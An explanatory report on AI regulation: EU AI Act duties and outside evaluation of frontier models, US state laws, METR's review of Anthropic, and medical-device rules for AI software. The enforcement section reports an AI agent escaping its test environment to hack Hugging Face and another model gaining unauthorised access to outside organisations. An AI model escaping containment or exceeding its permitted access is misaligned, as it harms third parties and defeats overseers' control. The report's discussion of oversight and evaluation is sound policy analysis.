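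Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is a rough measure of capability. Under European Commission guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the AI Act presumes that the model is among the most capable and poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model is less capable than would be expected from its compute. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk.

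### Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the provider must keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, for the authorities, and give separate documentation to companies that build on the model. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

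The Act's definition of systemic risk, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, covers risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Such a risk must be able to spread through products built on the model. It must also significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control as examples. A model that sometimes writes "left lung" for "right lung" could kill a patient, but this error is probably not a systemic risk under the Act.

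Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The article does not require providers to use outside evaluators.

### The code of practice

That requirement appears in the EU's code of practice, which independent experts wrote to help providers comply. The code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts following it as a way to show compliance. Providers that don't sign must show compliance by other adequate means.

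The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have these models evaluated by independent outsiders who have relevant expertise and protect confidential information. The evaluators get adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with few safety restrictions. Access to that version matters because a refusal may come from a safety filter that an attacker could bypass, even though the model can do the harmful task.

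A signatory may go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to another that has already been through the code's process. This avoids repeating work on minor variants, but the comparison relies partly on benchmark scores, which may not reveal a new ability. The second is when the signatory has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator, which could happen quite often because evaluators are scarce. This exception is reasonable for a company that started looking early, but it can also excuse companies whose models most need outside evaluation.

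In April 2026, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small firms with no model that the safety chapter would cover. xAI had signed only that chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

### The Commission's own evaluations

Under Article 92, the European Commission's AI Office may also evaluate a model itself, either to check compliance when the documents it has requested are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission may appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A provider that refuses access can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15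 million, whichever is higher.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand a general-purpose model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the infrastructure that runs it, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logs of the evaluators' activity. Otherwise, the provider could see which questions the evaluators asked and train the model to answer them well.

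The Commission also chooses the experts, whereas providers choose their own notified bodies. Before appointing an expert, it considers shared ownership, staff and resources, and contracts with any model provider over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. Banning experts with recent contracts would have made the group more independent but could have excluded many people who know how to test these models.

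The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) quotes EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen as saying that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

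The most serious inquiry concerns two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. Constantin adds that both had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and then sent formal requests. The enforcement steps made public so far are requests for information, not Article 92 evaluations.

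Lawyers quoted in the coverage argue that the Act exempts research and testing, so it would not cover these incidents. The exemption covers work on a model before it goes on the market. But the duty to assess systemic risks includes risks from a model's development, so the Commission can argue that a company selling the model must also account for what happened in its laboratory. That argument is weaker if the model in the incident was never released. Only the EU Court of Justice can settle this authoritatively.

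The AI Office will also find it hard to use these powers widely. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) describes a problem that more staff would not solve. Providers still largely decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose that they made these choices. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. It would at least let the AI Office ask why one company tested for a week whether its model could help with cyberattacks, while another tested for two months.

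### California and New York

California and New York also regulate the most capable models, but neither state requires an outside audit. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and describe in it how they use third parties to assess those risks. When they release a new model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, though they can lawfully report that none were. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

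New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended law is due to apply from 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The bill the legislature first passed would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so descriptions of the law written in 2025 can be misleading.

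| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Applies, with enforcement since August 2026 | Not required by the article, though the provider must evaluate the model |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Required for models with systemic risk, with two exceptions |
| SB 53 | In force | The company must disclose the role of outside evaluators |
| RAISE Act | Signed and amended, due to apply from January 2027 | Disclosure only |

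Disclosure can still affect behaviour, because California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a company that breaks its published framework or makes false statements about its risks. But the attorney general first needs evidence of a violation, and the law does not provide for an outside evaluator who could find it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outside evaluation of the leading AI companies still depends heavily on their consent. On 5 November 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. AI that speeds up AI research could leave less time to find and correct dangerous behaviour, and Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for such acceleration.

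Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The estimate may not hold for open-ended research, where success is harder to define and measure. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

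METR had already criticised the company's reasoning in May, when its review (METR, 2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models, which METR considered weak because of its sample size, framing and answer categories. In November, METR could make its own estimate from the company's data, which is much stronger evidence than a critique of the company's argument.

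Readers cannot fully check that estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. The reason is plausible, but the public must rely on METR's judgement of the redacted evidence. A regulator or second evaluator with access to the unredacted version could check the estimate without publishing the data.

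On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. Because the threshold comes from Anthropic's own policy, METR assessed the company against its own commitment and did not establish whether it complied with the AI Act or any other law, and METR has no power to fine Anthropic or stop a release.

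### A hospital product built on someone else's model

A hospital could not learn from any of these evaluations whether a model drafts good radiology reports. If a supplier builds a product for drafting them on another company's language model, and device law requires an outside assessor for that product, the two companies' duties will divide roughly as follows once the high-risk rules begin.

| Matter | Model provider | Hospital supplier |
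|---|---|---|
| General abilities and limits | Documents them for the supplier | Decides whether the model suits the product |
| Systemic risks, such as help with cyberattacks | Evaluates them if the model poses systemic risk | No duty under Article 55 |
| Errors in drafted reports | No specific duty | Tests for them and reduces them |
| Logs, instructions and human oversight | Explains how to integrate the model | Builds and tests them |
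| Conformity assessment and CE mark | None for the model alone | Completes the procedure for the whole product |

The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XII* reproduces the minimum content of the documentation that the supplier receives. This content includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, architecture and accepted formats, and the type and origin of its training data. A supplier should read the use policy first, because it may restrict medical uses.

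The list does not include evaluation results. The provider must record these for the authorities, but it has to give the supplier only enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act, subject to trade secrets. So the supplier may learn that the training data included medical text, but not how many radiology reports it contained, what languages they were in, or whether they included the supplier's own test cases.

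During the conformity assessment, a notified body may ask for training data that the supplier never had. Article 25 partly addresses this by requiring the supplier of a high-risk system and the companies that provide its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the supplier needs to comply. A large hospital software company may be able to negotiate good terms, but a start-up may have to accept the model provider's standard contract. Suppliers would be wise to settle the terms before building the product, since replacing the model later could mean repeating most of the tests.

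If the supplier trains the model further on radiology reports, it will almost certainly not become the model's provider. The Commission's guidelines set the limit at one-third of the original training compute, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model trained with 10²⁵. Training a model with 100 billion parameters once on 200,000 reports of 500 tokens (word fragments) each takes roughly 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than one fifty-thousandth of the limit. But even this much training can change how the model behaves, so the original provider's evaluations may no longer describe it, and the supplier still has to test the altered model.

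The provider of an open-source model without systemic risk may owe the supplier no documentation. But the supplier can download the weights, keep a fixed version and run as many tests as it can afford. If it uses a model over the internet instead, it gets documentation but depends on the provider to keep the same version available.

In either case, the supplier has to test the finished product on scans and reports like those its customers handle. It should count missing findings, invented findings and findings placed on the wrong side of the body, and measure how often radiologists catch these errors before signing the report. The model provider cannot do this testing in advance because it does not know what interface the supplier will build or which patients the hospital will treat.

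If the model's documentation is inadequate, the supplier can complain to the European Commission through the channel described in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The supplier must identify itself and give reasons, and the Commission treats the complaint as confidential. Even so, the model provider may easily identify a supplier that has already asked it for the missing information, and the supplier may hesitate to report a company its product depends on.

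## When AI software counts as a medical device

Before a supplier of report-drafting software can tell whether it needs a notified body, it has to establish whether its product is a medical device. Under the MDR, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. The same language model can therefore be part of a device in one product but not in another.

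The MDR's definition of intended purpose covers the label, manual, sales material, promotional statements and the manufacturer's clinical evaluation, so a manufacturer can't define it in the manual alone. If a manufacturer describes the output as "for information only" in the manual but promises on its website to find tumours early, both statements count towards the intended purpose.

National authorities and manufacturers work from *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), a document that is not legally binding, from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which consists of member state representatives. Under the guidance, software is a device only if it does more than store, transmit or simply search for data, acts for the benefit of individual patients, and has a medical purpose. The risk of harm is not a criterion, so hospital scheduling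 software is not a device, even though losing an urgent appointment could lead to a patient's death. In a large hospital software system, the module that calculates chemotherapy doses can be a device while the invoicing module is not.

Software that relies mainly on laboratory tests of blood or tissue falls under a related law, the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), which has its own risk classes.

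### Rule 11 and the risk classes

The MDR has four risk classes, I (lowest), IIa, IIb and III, and Rule 11 assigns most software to one of them. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they may cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors the body is in class IIa, or IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

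A literal reading of "may cause death" could put much diagnostic software in class III, because a missed diagnosis can kill. The Coordination Group reads the rule more narrowly, considering what harm is reasonably likely if the software's information is wrong. It also offers a table, based on work by an international forum of device regulators, that combines the patient's condition with the importance of the information.

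| Patient's condition | Software diagnoses or treats | Software drives clinical management | Software only informs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

Software that diagnoses acute stroke from images is in class III. A program that ranks chemotherapy options for a doctor is only in class IIa, even though cancer is a critical disease, because the group considers that the program merely informs the decision. The X-ray software that moves patients with a possible collapsed lung up the queue would probably be in class IIb. If its maker advertised the same software as diagnosing the collapsed lung, the table would point to class III, so the class can depend on how the maker describes the product.

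The table contains no class I. The group's few examples of class I software include an app that helps couples conceive by tracking fertility and one that turns symbols into speech for people who have difficulty talking. The law firm Gleiss Lutz concludes that virtually no medical software is in class I under the current rule. The class matters because software in class IIa or above needs a notified body, and any AI device that needs one is high-risk under the AI Act.

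In December 2025, the European Commission proposed to change Rule 11. A Commission official said the aim was to avoid high classes for software with little effect on patients, according to *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical*, a report by RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) notes that software moved to a low enough class would no longer need a notified body. It would also leave the AI Act's high-risk category, unless Annex III listed its use. So a change presented as a correction to device law would remove two sets of outside checks for such software. COCIR, a manufacturers' trade association, objects in its *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* that key terms in the proposal are too open to interpretation.

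### The American exclusion for decision support

American device law also starts from intended use, but in 2016 Congress excluded some software that helps health professionals make decisions. To qualify, a software function must meet four conditions:

- it does not process medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart trace
- it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline
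- it supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, not a patient
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is dated 29 January and makes a minor correction to a version issued on 6 January. Like the European guidance, it is not binding. The 6 January version followed complaints that the FDA's 2022 interpretation had added conditions with no basis in the statute, as described in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Gonzalez and Newberger call it unusual that the agency made such changes without asking for public comment (*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026).

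The FDA still holds that software fails the third condition if it gives one specific answer instead of a list of options. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency does not intend to enforce device law against it. The software is still legally a device, and its maker depends on a policy that the FDA can change without an act of Congress.

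Under this policy, the FDA will not regulate a tool that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a suggested diagnosis, but a tool that analyses the image itself is a device. The hospital supplier's product drafts reports from the scans, so it is a device in the United States, as it would be in the EU.

Whether a program can escape enforcement also depends on how urgent its prediction is. One that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease can, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours can't. The FDA's reason is automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which gets worse when they have no time to check it.

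The fourth condition may be the hardest for language models to meet. In one of the FDA's examples, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and its maker discloses that it trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The program is still a device because the doctor can't see which information it used, which variables mattered most or whether the test data was independent of the training data. A language model can explain its advice fluently, but a doctor can't easily tell whether the explanation describes how the model reached that advice.

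The European rules contain no comparable exclusion. For example, a program might use the age and daily step count of a patient with chronic lung disease to give a doctor a list of possible follow-up tests. The FDA does not treat this program as a device if the basis for its suggestions is explained well enough. Even with such an explanation, it is a device under the European guidance because it combines medical knowledge with a patient's data to recommend care.

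### Four products near the line

A wellness app that counts steps or suggests an earlier bedtime is, in practice, outside device regulation in both the EU and the United States. The European guidance lists fitness apps among non-medical software. The FDA has a policy of not regulating low-risk wellness products, which it kept when it replaced its 2019 guidance in January 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices and Clinical Decision*. If the maker adds an alarm to detect arrhythmia, the app becomes a device in the EU, and in the United States it would fall outside the wellness policy. American lawyers differ mainly in emphasis. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) concentrates on marketing claims and advises companies not to refer to specific diseases in them.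 JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* adds that the product's functions can also bring it under FDA oversight, so careful advertising may not be enough.

A literature search tool for doctors is not a device in the EU if it only retrieves documents. It can become one if it interprets questions in ordinary language and this contributes to a medical purpose. Prof. Valmed, which answers clinical questions from a curated database of guidelines and papers, received a CE mark as a class IIb device in 2025, according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*. In the United States, software that matches a patient's record to peer-reviewed papers can stay outside device law. But the FDA counts a program as a device if it ranks depression treatments without giving doctors the full study reports or showing which studies best fit the patient. The difficult case in Europe is a general search tool into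 which a doctor types one patient's age, symptoms and kidney function. If the tool returns a list of papers, it still resembles one that only retrieves documents, but that is hard to argue if it returns a dose.

In the EU, a symptom checker that suggests what may be wrong with a patient is a device, whether a patient or a doctor uses it. Its class is disputed. A checker that covers everything from colds to heart attacks could be in class IIa if it only informs the user, or in class III if it diagnoses critical conditions. In the United States, the exclusion covers only software for professionals, so a checker for patients is a device, although the FDA may decide not to enforce the rules for low-risk products. A similar tool that gives doctors a list of possible diagnoses may be exempt, unless it analyses images or raises an alarm for an emergency such as sepsis.

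Lawyers disagree most about tools that write up consultations, often called AI scribes. The European guidance treats speech-to-text systems as communication software, which is normally not a device, and the FDA's examples of non-device software include patient summaries. Blatti (2025), in *When Are LLMs for Clinical Documentation Considered Medical Devices*, acknowledges that scholars have mostly placed such tools outside device law, but argues that they belong within it because they select and organise the information from which a doctor then makes a diagnosis. If a scribe leaves out a patient's remark about chest pain, a doctor who later relies on the note may never consider a heart attack.

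Blatti is right about the risk, but the European guidance expressly excludes risk as a criterion. The better argument is that a language model does more than transmit speech, because it selects what to include. It remains open whether the maker intends that selection to serve diagnosis or only record-keeping. If the scribe also proposes a diagnosis or treatment, it becomes decision support in the EU and therefore a device, while in the United States it may still qualify for the exclusion.

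### A general chatbot and chest pain

A general chatbot that answers a question about chest pain is probably not a medical device, even though its answer may be medical advice in the ordinary sense. *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), from the British regulator MHRA, sets out the usual view that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claims, but that a model adapted or directed to medical purposes is likely to be one.

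The same model can therefore count as a medical device in one product and not in another. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) examines an app called Health Tracker: BP Monitor, which had an estimated five million downloads. Its "AI Doctor" used OpenAI's GPT-4 and introduced itself as a medical specialist. In one test, a tester reported chest pain and nausea that got worse on the stairs. The chatbot mentioned a possible heart problem but recommended rest and an appointment with a cardiologist, when it should have told the user to get help immediately. In another test, the user reported chest pain and shortness of breath after a long flight. The chatbot suggested jet lag and missed the possibility of a blood clot in the lung.

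The three test conversations show that the app could give dangerous advice, but not how often it did. Freyer and colleagues conclude that the app's claimed medical purpose made it a medical device, even though it opened with a disclaimer that it did not replace professional advice. None of the language-model health apps they identified in late 2024 was approved as a medical device in the EU or the United States.

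It is harder to say whether ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, is a medical device. Users can upload their health records and get help understanding test results and preparing for appointments. Team Consulting's *Regulation by design* (2026) quotes OpenAI's disclaimer that the product is not for diagnosis or treatment. Petrie-Flom Center (2026), a health law centre at Harvard, argues that such a statement is not enough to escape FDA regulation. In Britain, Clyde & Co's *ChatGPT Health* (2026) observes that some would say the product is already in medical use. The disclaimer also doesn't mention prevention, monitoring or prediction of disease, which are medical purposes under EU law too. Pye's *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK* (2026) reported in January 2026 that OpenAI was not initially offering the product in the UK or the EU while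 it worked through further compliance measures.

### Do chatbots that give medical advice need approval?

Stephen Gilbert and four colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* in June 2023 that AI chatbots based on large language models require approval as medical devices. They explained for the Digital Medicine Society's discussion event *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices* (2023) that language models become medical devices when they enter medical decision-making. Device law has no exception for software that communicates through conversation. A program that takes a person's symptoms and suggests a cause does the same job as a symptom checker, so it should meet the same requirements. Gilbert added in a statement from TU Dresden (2023) that the chatbots of the time fell short on bias control, explainability, oversight, validation and transparency. The group wanted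 developers to define a narrow medical purpose, restrict the model to that purpose and test how well it serves it.

Providers of general chatbots can reply that the law classifies a product by its manufacturer's intended use, and that they have disclaimed medical use. Search engines and encyclopaedias do not become medical devices just because people look up symptoms in them. If every product that might answer a health question needed approval, its provider would have to prove its performance for every disease or block health questions, even harmless ones about what a word in a doctor's letter means.

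However, a disclaimer is weak when the rest of the product contradicts it. In *Ambient voice technology enabled products*, its guidance on scribes, the British regulator MHRA rejects general disclaimers such as "not for diagnosis" if the company makes or implies medical claims elsewhere. This reasoning applies to an app with an "AI Doctor", but not to a general chatbot whose provider makes no such claims.

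Critics of the reply also point to foreseeable use. Digital Health's *One in four UK patients using AI and social media for health* reports a survey in which 34 per cent of people aged 16 to 25 turned to ChatGPT for health information, so providers should expect this use. But under the MDR, although the maker of a device must manage foreseeable misuse, such misuse does not by itself make a product a device. The AI Act is stricter about components of regulated products. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, their providers have to consider realistic failures as well as the stated purpose.

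Another answer is to look at what the models produce. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, instructed two popular models to stay within the FDA's limits for decision support. Both still readily gave the kind of advice that would make software a device. The study tested models from 2024, but the problem is general, because a company may be unable to keep its model within the narrow purpose stated in its terms of use. Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues, in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck*, apply similar reasoning to chatbots that behave like therapists.

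The arguments from actual output and foreseeable use are strong reasons to change the law. They are weaker as interpretations of current EU law, because its definition of a medical device depends on the manufacturer's intention. Output and use are most useful as evidence of that intention, for instance when a provider knows that its chatbot regularly suggests diagnoses and designs features around those conversations. Freyer and colleagues suggest a compromise in which products with a medical purpose count as devices, but regulators may choose not to enforce the rules for some of them. This would protect harmless uses but leave regulators to decide case by case which uses are harmless.

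Regulators have so far mostly explained or relaxed existing rules. The FDA has relaxed its approach to software for doctors but still treats software that makes recommendations to patients as a device. The British regulator, the MHRA, has been more willing to reconsider when software counts as a device. It held a workshop in February 2026 on how broad an intended purpose can be, described in its *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, and set up a national commission to recommend rules for AI in healthcare. Its guidance on AI scribes also asks makers to prevent foreseeable misuse through design before resorting to warnings. Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology AI scribes* notes that device makers already have to do this, but finds it unclear exactly what the guidance means for scribes.

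### Health uses that are high-risk without being devices

Some AI systems affect who gets care, how quickly or at what price, without helping to diagnose or treat anyone. Annex III of the AI Act covers several of these under essential services:

- systems with which public authorities, or organisations acting for them, decide whether people are eligible for public services, including healthcare
- systems that assess risks and set prices for individuals in health and life insurance
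- systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for sending ambulances or triage emergency patients.

Software that predicts who will develop diabetes so that an insurer can set premiums is not a medical device. Although the MDR lists prediction of disease as a medical purpose, this prediction isn't made to benefit the patient. The software is still high-risk under the AI Act, and its provider can't use the exemption for systems that pose little risk, because the software profiles people.

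If an insurer's pricing software or a public authority's eligibility system is not a medical device, its provider assesses it before use without a notified body, as with most listed uses.

Emergency triage can fall under both laws. Software that uses a patient's symptoms and vital signs to recommend how soon an emergency department doctor should see them is probably also a medical device. If so, the device procedure applies, usually with a notified body. A system that only decides which caller gets the next ambulance may have no medical purpose in the MDR's sense, so its provider would assess it itself, even though a wrong ranking could be just as deadly.

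Annex III does not list scribes, so whether they are medical devices is crucial, as Blatti points out. If a scribe is not a device, the AI Act does not require a conformity assessment, even by the maker.

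## How medical AI is assessed before sale

A blocked artery in the brain destroys more tissue every minute, so hospitals want a specialist to see the scan immediately. Several companies sell software that searches CT scans of the brain for such a blockage and sends an alert to the specialist's phone. To sell it, a company has to satisfy a private assessor in the European Union and a government agency in the United States. In Britain, the software may need no further assessment if it already has an EU certificate.

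### What a notified body examines

Under the EU guidance on risk classes, software that diagnoses acute stroke from images is in class III. Software that only alerts a specialist, who then makes the diagnosis, would probably be in class IIb. In both cases, the company needs a notified body to assess the software, and the MDR doesn't let it apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment. It must also disclose any earlier application that it withdrew or that another body refused. Without these rules, a company could collect several opinions and use the most favorable one.

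The notified body examines the company's quality management system, the product's technical documentation and the clinical evaluation. To assess the quality system, auditors visit the company and check, for instance, who may approve software changes, how staff investigate complaints from hospitals, and how the company supervises the contractors who label its scans.

The technical documentation must link each risk to a safeguard and each safeguard to a test. For stroke software, the risks include the obvious one, a missed blockage, as well as an alert that never reaches the phone because the hospital's network is down and a scan with slices too thick for the model to analyze. In the clinical evaluation, the company collects data on how well the software performs and whether patients benefit, and an assessor with clinical expertise decides whether the data support the company's claims.

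Assessors mostly judge evidence the company has produced. They can demand more tests, but they don't usually run the software on scans of their own.

How much technical documentation a notified body reads before issuing a certificate depends on the risk class. For class III, it reads the documentation for every product. For class IIb software, it needs to read the documentation for only one representative product in each "generic device group", meaning products with similar purposes or technology, and for class IIa only one in each broader category. So if a company sells five class IIb software products in the same group, the notified body can certify all five after reading the documentation for one, and it samples the others in later years.

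A device's class also affects what outsiders can learn about it. The maker of a class III device has to publish a summary of the device's safety and clinical performance, but the maker of class IIb software does not. The notified body's report is confidential in both cases. A company that describes its product as an alert and not a diagnosis therefore faces less scrutiny and has to publish less.

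Too few assessors were available when the MDR took effect in 2021. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), this created bottlenecks, and legislators extended the deadline for older devices to comply to the end of 2027 or 2028. Some software on sale in Europe today may therefore never have been assessed under the MDR. By December 2025, member states had designated 51 assessors under the MDR and 19 under the IVDR. The Commission also found that assessors' practices differ across the EU and that companies can't predict how long certification will take.

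### Adding the AI Act to the same assessment

The Medical Device Coordination Group and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board jointly endorsed *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), the official guidance on how the two laws fit together. The guidance, which is not legally binding, sets out which types of device need a notified body and are therefore high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act.

| Type of device | Notified body? | High-risk under Article 6(1)? |
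|---|---|---|
| MDR class I, ordinary | No | No |
| MDR class I, if sterile, measuring or a reusable surgical instrument | Yes | Yes |
| MDR classes IIa, IIb and III | Yes | Yes |
| Products without a medical purpose that the MDR also covers, such as cosmetic contact lenses | Yes, with some exceptions | Yes, with the same exceptions |
| IVDR class A, non-sterile | No | No |
| IVDR class A, sterile | Yes | Yes |
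| IVDR classes B, C and D | Yes | Yes |
| Devices that a health institution makes and uses itself, under the conditions of Article 5(5) | No | No |

A device's class determines its status under the AI Act, but that status never changes the class. For example, class IIb stroke software does not move to class III because it is high-risk under the AI Act.

The company will not need a second certificate, because the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the device procedure. The guidance strongly encourages manufacturers to combine their documents and procedures for the two laws.

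For the stroke software, the assessor will have to make some new checks. The training scans must include enough old patients and enough scans from each type of scanner. The system must keep a log that shows why it sent no alert on a particular night. A radiologist must be able to disregard the alert, and the instructions must explain when to do so. The AI Act also requires the company to consider fundamental rights, so the company has to look for differences in performance between ethnic groups even where the average is good.

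Human oversight does not always require that a person be able to stop the system. The Medical Device Coordination Group points out that a highly autonomous surgical robot should not let a person interrupt a critical step if doing so would endanger the patient. The manufacturer has to work out in its risk assessment when intervention helps.

The guidance leaves less outside scrutiny than the label "high-risk" suggests, because the sampling rules of device law still apply. A notified body can therefore certify a class IIa or IIb product as compliant with both device law and the AI Act without having read that product's documentation on training data or oversight.

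The other case is hospitals that build their own software. If a hospital's engineers write a stroke detector for its own patients and meet the MDR's conditions for in-house devices, no notified body examines it and it is not high-risk under Article 6(1). The detector may be just as dangerous as a commercial one, and the group promises further guidance because of the risks. The high-risk rules may still apply, though, because Annex III lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. If the detector counts as triage, the hospital would have to comply with those rules but could do the assessment itself.

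The high-risk rules for devices start in August 2028. The guidance gives August 2027 because it predates the Digital Omnibus, which delayed the start.

### The FDA's routes to market

In the United States, the FDA's own staff review the company's evidence. The company pays the agency a fee, but it can't take its application to a more lenient reviewer. The FDA sorts devices into classes I to III, which don't match the European classes, and offers three main routes to market.

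| Route | When it applies | What the company must show | Correct term for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k), named after a section of the statute | A similar device is already lawfully on the market | Substantial equivalence to that device | Cleared |
| De Novo | The device is new, but its risk is low or moderate | That general rules, with special ones for this type of device if needed, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Granted |
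| Premarket approval | The device is in class III, the highest | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness for this particular device, usually from clinical studies | Approved |

Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, so a product that a company advertises as "FDA-approved" has often only been cleared.

The older device in a 510(k) application is called the predicate. The FDA finds a new device substantially equivalent if it has the same intended use and the same technological characteristics as the predicate. If the technology differs, the device can still be cleared if the differences don't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness and the company has data showing that the device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. A device that has a new intended use or raises different questions needs one of the other routes.

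The first stroke alert software, ContaCT, had no predicate, so its maker, the American company Viz.ai, submitted a De Novo request. The FDA granted it in February 2018, creating a new class II type, "radiological computer aided triage and notification software", with special rules. Such software may alert specialists that an urgent scan is waiting, but it may not mark the suspicious spot on the original image or take any scan out of the normal queue. Its maker must submit test results for relevant groups of patients and types of scanner. Later competitors could name ContaCT as their predicate and use the 510(k) route.

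If a manufacturer wanted its product to outline the blockage and give a diagnosis, the product would have a different intended use and could no longer rely on ContaCT. The product's description matters as much in the United States as in Europe, but in the United States the FDA itself checks whether it fits.

A well-known weakness of equivalence is that small losses in accuracy can add up over successive products. Suppose the first product finds 90 of 100 blockages and the FDA accepts each successor if it finds at most two fewer than the one before. The fifth successor could then find only 80. In 2011, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine objected that comparing a device with earlier ones doesn't evaluate its safety and effectiveness if nobody evaluated the earlier ones either. This objection is weaker for stroke alerts, because the first product went through De Novo review and the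 special rules require test results for each new one. Even so, a company can get a product cleared by showing that it resembles one already on sale, without showing that patients do better with it.

Private reviewers have a small part in this system. A company can pay an FDA-accredited firm to review its 510(k) application for certain types of low- and moderate-risk device. The scheme doesn't cover premarket approval or De Novo requests. The firm sends the FDA a recommendation, and the FDA decides whether to clear the device. In Europe, by contrast, a notified body issues the certificate itself.

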